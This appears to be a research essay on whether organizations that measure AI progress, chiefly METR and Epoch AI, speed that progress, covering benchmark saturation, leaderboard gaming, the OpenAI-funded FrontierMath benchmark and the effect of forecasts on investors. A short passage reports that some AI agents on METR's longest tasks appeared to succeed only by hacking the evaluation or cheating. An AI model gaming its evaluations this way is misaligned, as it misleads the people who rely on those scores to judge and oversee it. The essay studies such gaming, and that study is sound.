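The first FrontierMath score comes from a later call for proposals by Coefficient Giving, which worried that tests were saturating too fast to support safety commitments. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on many subjects, come from the newsletter Understanding AI. The exam was written after leading models had all scored 88–93% on an older test, MMLU. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, led the work on MMLU and helped create both Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, so people who worry about AI have repeatedly supplied developers with new targets.

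METR has had the same problem. According to the January note, the suite had too few tasks longer than two hours. METR expanded it that month, but by February METR (2026) called the expanded version "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in mid-January her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. About five weeks later, METR measured roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, so the suite could do little to distinguish it from a more capable model.

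Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

In November 2026 METR published results from a new suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so the scale has become less certain at the top, where the best models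 are.

### Shifted ability

The time horizon mainly covers software work, and *METR Time Horizons* points out that labs focus disproportionately on this area. When METR applied its method to operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Models are also weaker at judgment. In its November tests, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

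One would expect this pattern if benchmarks had drawn effort toward software, but also if they had not, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can in software. Judgment has also improved. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, against "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody has shown that judgment improved more slowly than it would have without benchmarks, which would be necessary to establish that benchmarks had shifted ability.

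If benchmarks do shift models' abilities toward the tested tasks, a shift toward METR's tasks could speed up AI progress more than an equal improvement spread over every kind of work. METR picks many of its tasks for their relevance to automating AI research. Before the release of Opus 5.5, for instance, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, one of them based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. If a lab moved effort from legal drafting to tasks like that, its model might be no more capable overall, but AI progress would speed up because the model would be more help in building the next one.

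### Scores that rise without ability

Developers have tuned models to a public ranking. Chatbot Arena, run by the organization LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers and ranks models by the users' votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had optimized for conversation. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked around 32nd.

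Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the Arena before the Llama 4 launch. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best gets a flattering score even if the variants are equally good. If random error is normally distributed, the best score among 27 such variants will be about two standard deviations too high on average. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. With the largest share, its win rate on a test modeled on the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score did not improve. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could test models before release.

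The Arena was probably easy to game, since voters may prefer a friendlier or longer answer to a better one. Results on tests with definite answers are more reassuring about the leading labs. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a new set of school arithmetic problems to match GSM8k, a widely used public benchmark. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by as much as 8%, but the frontier models showed little sign of overfitting to the old ones.

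Agents can also inflate a score by themselves. METR found that some runs on its longest tasks appeared successful only because the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. METR has people review and rescore suspicious runs, so cheating affects its published time horizon less than it would affect an unchecked benchmark.

The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is much larger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By Faisal's account, the internal figures were about 16 and nine minutes, so the extrapolations were roughly nine and six hours.

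Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a model's time horizon as the length of job one can hand it, but it is poor evidence that labs have gamed METR's tests. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while a lab employee's task may depend on months of context, so a gap would exist even if no developer had ever seen a METR task. Naam also reports that the gap is growing, which is more suggestive of gaming. But even without gaming, models would improve faster on self-contained, clearly specified tasks if those are the easiest to train on.

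### Evidence about METR's own tasks

METR ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether a lab trained toward METR's benchmark. Of the 228 tasks in the suite it used in early 2026, 34 were public, with a request that nobody train on them. In March, METR (2026) recalculated models' time horizons without those tasks. Most horizons moved by 5–10%, some upward, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

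Almost all of the fall came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one task that its predecessor had always failed, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects that the result mostly reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

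That explanation seems more likely, partly because all five of the suite's RE-Bench tasks are public. Removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of work, optimizing machine-learning code, at which Opus 4.6 did well on other tests. The comparison therefore can't distinguish practice on these five tasks from general skill at optimization. It also wouldn't reveal whether a lab had trained on imitations of METR's private tasks, because public and private scores would then rise together.

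There is no public proof that a frontier lab trained a model to do well on METR's tasks, but it can't be ruled out because labs don't publish lists of their training environments. Labs clearly pay attention to monitors' measures. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and advertises its scores on outside benchmarks, and OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath.

### Whether the scores would have risen anyway

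Labs earn money from coding agents, and they would have trained models on long software tasks even if METR had never existed. If monitors pick tasks that they expect models to manage within two years, and they are right, scores will rise steeply after the benchmark's release whether or not publishing it helped. A steep rise therefore can't establish that the benchmark accelerated progress.

Running old models on new tasks is more informative because it shows how fast ability was growing before the tasks existed. METR did this with models going back to 2019. When it first published the time-horizon plot in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the whole period, but about every four months among models since 2024. The November 2026 figure, 3.6 months, is only slightly shorter. Growth appears to have sped up before the plot was published and changed little afterwards,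 which counts against a large effect from the plot.

Two problems with the measure weaken that conclusion. First, METR (2026) reported that the January expansion of the suite by itself cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, a bigger change than the one in question. Second, equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the earlier speed-up may be an artifact. If so, keeping the same doubling time on longer tasks required faster underlying progress after the plot came out. That would fit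 the critics' account, though growing compute and AI's help with research could also explain it.

An experiment could do better. A monitor could write tasks in several areas, test every new model on all of them, and publish the areas in random order. Let P be the average score in the published areas and U the average in the unpublished ones, with 0 for before publication and 1 for after. The estimated effect of publication is

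(P₁ − P₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

Publishing in random order stops the monitor from starting with the areas where it already expects fast progress. If the monitor also held back half of the tasks in each published area, it could check for inflated scores, since a real ability should raise scores on both halves. If progress in the unpublished areas fell below its earlier trend, some of the estimated effect would come from developers shifting effort away from those areas rather than from a net gain.

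No monitor has run such an experiment. It would need enough areas to average out chance and little spillover between them, but training on one kind of task often improves a model at others. The monitor would also have to leave finished benchmarks unpublished for perhaps a year, about as long as scores on the Remote Labor Index took to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

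## Lab money and benchmark access: the FrontierMath case

Developers who want to do well on an outside benchmark usually have to work from its description and a few sample tasks. OpenAI had most of FrontierMath's problems and answers because it had paid Epoch AI to make the benchmark. For more than two months after the release, few people outside the two organizations knew this.

### How the arrangement came out

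Epoch AI wanted a mathematics test that models couldn't pass by remembering published answers. More than 60 mathematicians helped create original problems, with answers that a program could check. The easiest resembled olympiad or hard undergraduate questions, and the hardest resembled research problems from early in a doctorate. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest might resist AI for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. When FrontierMath came out on November 7, 2024, Epoch AI reported that none of the six leading models it had tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

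After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, Epoch approached several potential funders and settled on OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the organization asked for permission before the November release but received it only ahead of the announcement of o3, a new OpenAI model.

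On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against 2% for the best earlier model. The same day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* describes, Epoch added a sentence to its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. In that sentence, Epoch didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not told the contributing mathematicians about the deal. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in reply. The press covered the story, including in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), and Epoch published a fuller account of the deal.

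### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had access to the statements and solutions for 250, and Epoch planned to give it only the statements for the other 50. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Google or Anthropic could therefore get a score from Epoch, while OpenAI could run the test itself as often as it liked.

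Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Outsiders could not check whether the company kept this promise. As he described it, the promise covered only training, so OpenAI could have kept it and still used the problems to choose between versions of a model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied this too, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

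The 50 problems were meant to be a hold-out set, a part of a benchmark that the maker keeps from developers to check their scores. Epoch was still finalizing the set in January, so nobody could have used it to check o3's score in December, but Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed and OpenAI had never seen it. OpenAI was also due to receive the problem statements. A lab with these can pay mathematicians to work out the answers, though cheating this way would be laborious.

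### What Epoch AI told the mathematicians

Critics accused Epoch of misleading its contributors, lending its name to a score nobody could trust, and helping OpenAI build more capable models. People often merged these complaints, but each could be true without the others.

The complaint about contributors is the best established. According to the forum post that The Decoder summarizes, they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding. Epoch AI later said the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Both statements can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name, but then Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, which was probably what mattered most to them.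 In June 2025 Epoch's director acknowledged that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.

This was wrong whatever OpenAI did with the problems. Some mathematicians might have refused to work for an AI company, and others might have asked for more money. Epoch reportedly paid around $300 to $1,000 per problem, and people often accept less from a nonprofit than from a company like OpenAI.

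### Whether the score could be trusted

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that the o3 presentation was "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the FrontierMath problems, directly or indirectly. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

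Even a finished hold-out set would have only partly answered Marcus. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of such problems. Its score on 50 of them has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so it would usually score between 13% and 37%. A test that size would have exposed a model that had memorized the answers and could otherwise solve only 2%, but it would probably have missed an advantage of five percentage points.

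TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch released its own results for o3 on April 18, 2025. Gülen's (2025) *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* puts the score at about 10%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it did a lot of computation on each problem. Epoch tested a different version of the model, and the version that OpenAI released in April used less computation, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating, though the December figure misled anyone who took it as a description of the product.

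Tier 4, a later and harder set of problems, allowed a cleaner comparison because OpenAI had 28 of its 48 private problems, with solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and that five of the eight were among those withheld. The model solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. If access had inflated the score, one would expect the opposite. The results give no sign of a large advantage from access, though eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small one.

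Errors in the answers turned out to be a bigger problem than OpenAI's access. According to 量子位, OpenAI noticed more errors in FrontierMath than expected while testing its models. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems for mathematicians to review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had warned of fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Both of o3's scores come from the uncorrected version. Wrong answers in the key usually lower a score, so o3 may have solved more problems than either score shows.

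Keeping the problems secret had kept them out of training data, but it had also prevented mathematicians and rival labs from finding the mistakes. Errors in the answer key do make it easier to catch a model that has memorized the answers, because it will reproduce the errors.

### Whether the benchmark helped OpenAI build better models

Some contributors may have joined because they were worried about AI and wanted the public to have warning of dangerous abilities. They had reason to be upset if the problems they wrote were helping OpenAI develop those abilities sooner. The main concern was that OpenAI could run FrontierMath on hundreds of small experimental models, whereas Epoch's published evaluations give a lab one score for a finished model.

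FrontierMath was probably not much use at first for comparing changes to a model. In November 2024 the best models solved under 2% of the problems, and small experimental models would have solved almost none, so a researcher testing two changes on them couldn't have told which was better. OpenAI also had little time to use the benchmark. Epoch hired Glazer to join the project in September 2024, according to Scientific American, and OpenAI announced o3 in December.

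The benchmark became more informative once models could solve a fair number of the problems. By April 2025 Glazer had found that OpenAI's smaller o4-mini could solve around 20% of them. If FrontierMath helped OpenAI, it more likely helped with models after o3, and McAleese's denial doesn't cover those.

Exclusive access doesn't seem to have given OpenAI a lasting lead. According to 量子位, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the corrected Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. The gap is about three problems, too small to tell us much about which model was better. But Anthropic didn't have the private problems and answers, so its score shows that a lab could reach this level without them. The access may still have helped OpenAI in 2025, when its models were still failing most of the benchmark, but there is no public record of how OpenAI used the problems then.

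FrontierMath probably had little effect on the pace of AI, because the labs already had plenty of hard mathematics to train on and could hire mathematicians themselves. Contributors who wanted no part in OpenAI's work could still reasonably object.

### What Epoch AI changed

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June, it admitted that having OpenAI as the only lab with access had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them, and name each benchmark's funders when releasing it.

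Tier 4 came out that July, but OpenAI had commissioned it before the June promises and was again the only AI company with access. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, often after several weeks of research. The main improvement was a larger hold-out set, which contained about two-fifths of the private problems instead of a sixth.

When FrontierMath was released, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98%. The unrounded score was 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that remained private after the corrections. Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's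 solution was close to his own.

Epoch kept its promises more fully with a new benchmark of *unsolved* problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. A grant from Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. The first 14 problems came from mathematicians who wanted to see them solved. Nobody knows the solutions yet, so no lab can obtain them in advance. Each problem has a program, called a verifier, that can check a proposed solution. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry, which is hard to do but quick to check.

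Anyone can read the problems, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI commits to granting that access uniformly and never exclusively. Buyers must notify Epoch and the problem's contributor if a solution passes, so the public may learn what a lab's unreleased models can do. As of July 2026, however, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. It has therefore kept part of its old advantage, although the terms are open to everyone. Other labs can send Epoch a solution to check, but only OpenAI can check thousands of attempts on its own computers.

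Epoch AI's newest problem set doesn't give any lab such an advantage, because Epoch has published the problems and the testing code. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems that Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician, posed or studied. Models must write proofs that the public proof checker Lean can verify. One model, Astra, solved two of the problems (3%) within a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. In further attempts, most with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. By October 29, people and AI systems had together solved 17, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

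### Why monitors sell to labs

Hard benchmarks are expensive and don't last. Epoch says its main cost for Open Problems is paying mathematicians, and it retires each problem once someone solves it. At $300 per problem, testing a model once on all 68 Erdős problems can cost up to $20,400. Including extra attempts, Epoch used over $220,000 of computing to get Astra's five solutions.

Governments and the public benefit from benchmark results, but they can read them for free and have little reason to pay. A lab has more reason to, because it can test its own models on the benchmark and advertise their scores. It will pay most for something its competitors don't have, such as the problems themselves or the right to decide when its involvement becomes public. Selling these makes a monitor's results less credible, but a monitor that needs money is tempted to do so even if everyone involved means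 well.

The hope of repeat business gives Epoch AI another reason not to embarrass the labs that pay it, even though it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on such work. Epoch's *Funders* shows that OpenAI returned in 2026 to pay for the audit of FrontierMath's data and for access to a verifier. Google DeepMind paid Epoch to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath, and xAI paid for model evaluations.

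There is no sign that this has affected Epoch's published scores. While developing Tier 4 for OpenAI, Epoch reported a score of about 10% for o3, for which OpenAI had advertised 25%. Lab money may have more influence on which benchmarks exist. OpenAI paid for mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, which are also the easiest kind to use in training. But Epoch had its own reasons to want such problems, since they are easy to grade, and nobody can know what it would have built with other funding.

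Donors, rather than OpenAI, might have been able to pay for FrontierMath. At fees of $300 to $1,000 each, 300 problems would have cost $90,000 to $300,000, or 2% to 7% of the $4.1 million that Epoch received from Open Philanthropy in April 2024. Salaries, review and testing would have added to the cost, and Epoch had other uses for the grant. Open Philanthropy later gave $70,000 specifically to improve FrontierMath, two months after the arrangement with OpenAI became widely known.

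## How forecasts and trend lines move investors

Investors can use a monitor's published trend lines without a contract. If they conclude from a trend line that AI will soon earn much more than they had assumed, they may invest sooner. Developers can then buy chips and hire staff earlier, which may speed up progress, though any of these steps can fail.

### From expected returns to faster progress

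A forecast raises investors' expected returns only if they don't already believe it and can buy an asset that would gain value if it came true. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 may also expect competition to pass the gains on to customers, or governments to restrict the labs. Some forecasts also give investors little reason to buy shares. AI kills everyone in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

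An investor convinced by a forecast may still not give developers any money. Someone who buys a Microsoft share on the stock exchange pays whoever sold it. Microsoft benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to issue new shares or pay staff in stock. Private funding rounds and loans provide new money, but for years the largest technology companies paid for data centers mostly out of profits, so they depended less on what outsiders believed. This is changing. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. If they borrow to cover the difference, their lenders' expectations will matter more.

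The money must then buy something that wouldn't otherwise have existed. While chip factories are at full capacity, extra money mostly raises prices and determines who gets the chips. Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but a new factory takes years to build, and a large grid connection can take years too. Finally, many of the chips serve customers instead of researchers, and doubling the compute for experiments doesn't double the speed of research.

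### Forecasts that change what they predict

The sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) how a false belief can become true because people act on it. In his main example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If farmers plant less wheat because experts predict a glut, the glut may never come.

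Depositors can break a bank all by themselves, but investors can't make a training method work by believing in it. A forecast about AI is therefore likely to fulfill itself only in part. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in T₀ years if investors went on expecting it in E years. A forecaster who publishes a date F years away changes the arrival time to

T = T₀ + k(F − E),

where k measures how strongly people react. Let T₀ be 10, E be 20 and k be 0.1. A forecast of five years then makes AI arrive in 8.5 years. It has brought AI forward by a year and a half and is still wrong by three and a half. If the forecast mainly alarms governments into restricting AI, k is negative. At −0.1, the same forecast would delay AI to 11.5 years.

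A forecaster who wants to be right has to allow for the reaction to the forecast. In the example with k at 0.1, publishing "10 years" makes the true answer 9, publishing "9 years" makes it 8.9, and further corrections settle at about 8.89. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, develops a general theory of such feedback for machine learning. For instance, if a bank charges a borrower more because its model predicts a default, the higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, and proves that repeated retraining leads to such a model if people react weakly enough.

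Investors often can't reverse their reactions to a forecast, though the example assumes they can. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, but anyone who had already built a data center because of the earlier dates could not undo the construction. A forecast whose dates are too early may therefore speed up AI development even if the forecaster corrects it within months.

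Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, criticized *AI 2027* along these lines. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she gives the example of venture capital, where hype about a product attracts money that then helps it win. She wanted the scenario to show readers where they could change the outcome. By her account, Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they would have that much influence. He also told her they would offer policy recommendations later. Huang thinks he probably underrates his influence. Her example works best for products competing in the same market, where money can decide which one wins. It is weaker evidence that investors can make a whole technology arrive sooner.

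### Moore's law as a schedule

The best historical example of a trend line that became a plan comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

From the early 1990s, the US chip industry turned Moore's law into formal roadmaps, which became international at the end of the decade. They listed, year by year, how small a chip's features would have to be and which manufacturing problems still had no known solution. A company that made lithography machines could design one for a chip that didn't exist yet, because it knew chipmakers and chemical suppliers were working toward the same date. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every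 company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with it. In the late 1990s, companies tried to get ahead of the roadmap, and the time between chip generations fell from about three years to two.

The schedule was expensive to keep. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Belief in the trend helped justify that spending but couldn't overcome physical limits forever. In 2015 Intel said its pace had slowed to about two and a half years, and soon afterwards the industry published its last international roadmap under the old name.

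Monitors' trend lines do less to coordinate an industry. A memory manufacturer can't work out from METR's time-horizon chart what to build by 2028. Epoch AI's work on scaling is more useful for planning. In 2024 it projected that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, and it estimated the electricity and chips they would need. A power company could plan around those estimates, though it would probably give more weight to a signed order from Microsoft.

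### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his own AI forecast. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and that June he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay that extrapolated scaling trends to AGI and then to superintelligence. He relied on Epoch AI's estimates of past growth in training compute. He launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essay. According to Fortune (2025), its early backers included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and its research director was Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecaster. Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, an investor could "maybe make 100x".

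*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article that credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget by 2027 and that traditional software firms would struggle. Financiers now speak of the "Leopold trade", buying shares in data-center suppliers and betting against vulnerable software companies.

The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Fortune (2026) puts its peak capital at $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* says only that it managed more than $20 billion before the summer of 2026. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. In July, traders who doubted that AI spending would pay off pushed memory-chip shares down by about 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its listed holdings to the investment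 firm Citadel at a discount.

The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September because it had gained 439% in the first half. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner repeated the forecast after the loss, in a letter of more than 160 pages on November 24. The fund manages more than $10 billion and is closed to new money for now, but Hedgeweek reports that he may raise more in 2027.

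Some people who worry about AI think he has made the danger worse. One former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy", and that at the size of his fund "you're meaningfully providing capital". Whether the fund provides capital depends on what it buys. In early 2025 it disclosed about $459 million in call options on Intel, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Buying these options from other traders gives Intel no money. According to Fortune (2026), the fund's largest holding by early 2026 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for generating power, and it had new or larger stakes in the cloud company CoreWeave and the crypto-mining company Cipher Mining. Companies that must raise money to grow benefit more from a higher share price than Microsoft does, so these purchases may have helped to build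 some capacity earlier.

The fund's stake in Anthropic is a more direct link to a frontier lab, but a small one. It was worth an estimated $5 billion in November, about 0.4% of the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking in its public offering. Much of that $5 billion may be growth since the fund bought the stake, in which case Anthropic received far less.

Aschenbrenner may have moved more money by influencing other investors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." But an AI governance expert told Fortune that his essay repackaged what was already common wisdom inside the labs. The essay opens by describing how companies' plans had already grown from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones. The companies spending the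 most didn't need him to tell them about scaling, although their lenders might have.

### Monitors' charts in investors' reports

Professional investors cite organizations that monitor AI progress. In *2026: This is AGI* (2026), Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture firm Sequoia extended METR's time-horizon trend to project that by 2028 agents would reliably complete tasks that take an expert a full day, and by 2034 tasks that take a full year. They urged founders to plan more ambitious products. The venture firm BOND used Epoch AI's data on training compute in *Trends – Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which circulated widely among investors.

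These citations prove that investors read the charts, but not that the charts changed any decision. Sequoia already owned part of OpenAI, and a firm with money in AI has reason to publish evidence that makes AI look promising. Better evidence of an effect would be a fund's internal memos from before and after it saw the chart, or at least an investor who turned down a deal and later returned to it because of METR's numbers.

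Monitors also publish findings that should discourage investors. In July 2025 METR reported a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools. Any estimate of how much the time-horizon chart promotes the labs should subtract the effect of results like this one. Even an optimistic chart can underestimate progress. Grady and Huang assumed that the time horizon would double about every seven months, but by November METR was measuring a doubling time of about half that.

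### What asset prices show

If forecasts of powerful AI had persuaded investors generally, their beliefs might show in interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument on a web forum in January 2023 and developed it in a paper that November. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today. So do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. A standard formula for the real interest rate r, the rate after inflation, is

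r = ρ + δ + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define AI as transformative and aligned if it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. With ρ at 1%, no risk of extinction and γ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

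Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first wrote. They concluded in their forum post that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. In both cases, investors as a whole had not accepted short timelines. If they had, the formula suggests that the same belief that makes AI companies attractive would also raise their borrowing costs, which would limit the investor mechanism.

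Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth would raise both companies' profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, while a risk of extinction would lower the value of every share. A boom in AI shares may therefore mean only that investors expect AI companies to be profitable in an otherwise ordinary economy.

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted at least 15 trading days. In their simplest model, this means each release made investors expect slower growth, or think both extinction and limitless abundance less likely. Forecasters were moving their AGI dates earlier at the time, so one would have expected the opposite.

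The pattern became less clear when Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more models whose weights anyone can download. Across 47 releases, long-term bond yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed models, rose by about as much around open ones, and barely changed overall. Björkegren also checked whether yields moved differently when Metaculus forecasters had moved their predicted date for AGI earlier, and found no meaningful difference. Of these results, this is the closest to a test of whether forecasts affect markets, but it is a weak test because the same releases moved both the forecasts and the bonds.

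Economists disagree about whether expecting transformative AI should raise or lower interest rates. In a model by Maresca (2025), households accept lower returns from productive capital because owning wealth when transformative AI arrives has strategic value. Beliefs alone could then push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Critics of forecasting fear almost exactly this mechanism, though here it appears in a model and not in data. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by the same economist in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, so labs could find it harder to raise money by selling shares even as safe borrowing became cheaper. If this model is right, low bond yields don't show that investors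 have ignored AI forecasts.

A direct test would measure how the share prices and borrowing costs of AI companies change just after a monitor publishes something surprising. *AI 2027*, the most famous forecast, can't be used for this test. It came out on April 3, 2025, the day after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and US shares fell by almost 5% that day for unrelated reasons.

### How much a shift in spending could matter

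By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count. This includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so annual figures make a better comparison. By Fortune's figures from that month, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total for these four is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

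Suppose a report persuades investors to put $10 billion into AI computing six months earlier than they otherwise would. This is a generous assumption, since Aschenbrenner's whole fund manages roughly that much. Yet $10 billion is only a third of one percent of the $3 trillion, and the four companies spend that much every five days.

To turn the money into time, assume that:

- the $10 billion buys chips without taking them from anyone else;
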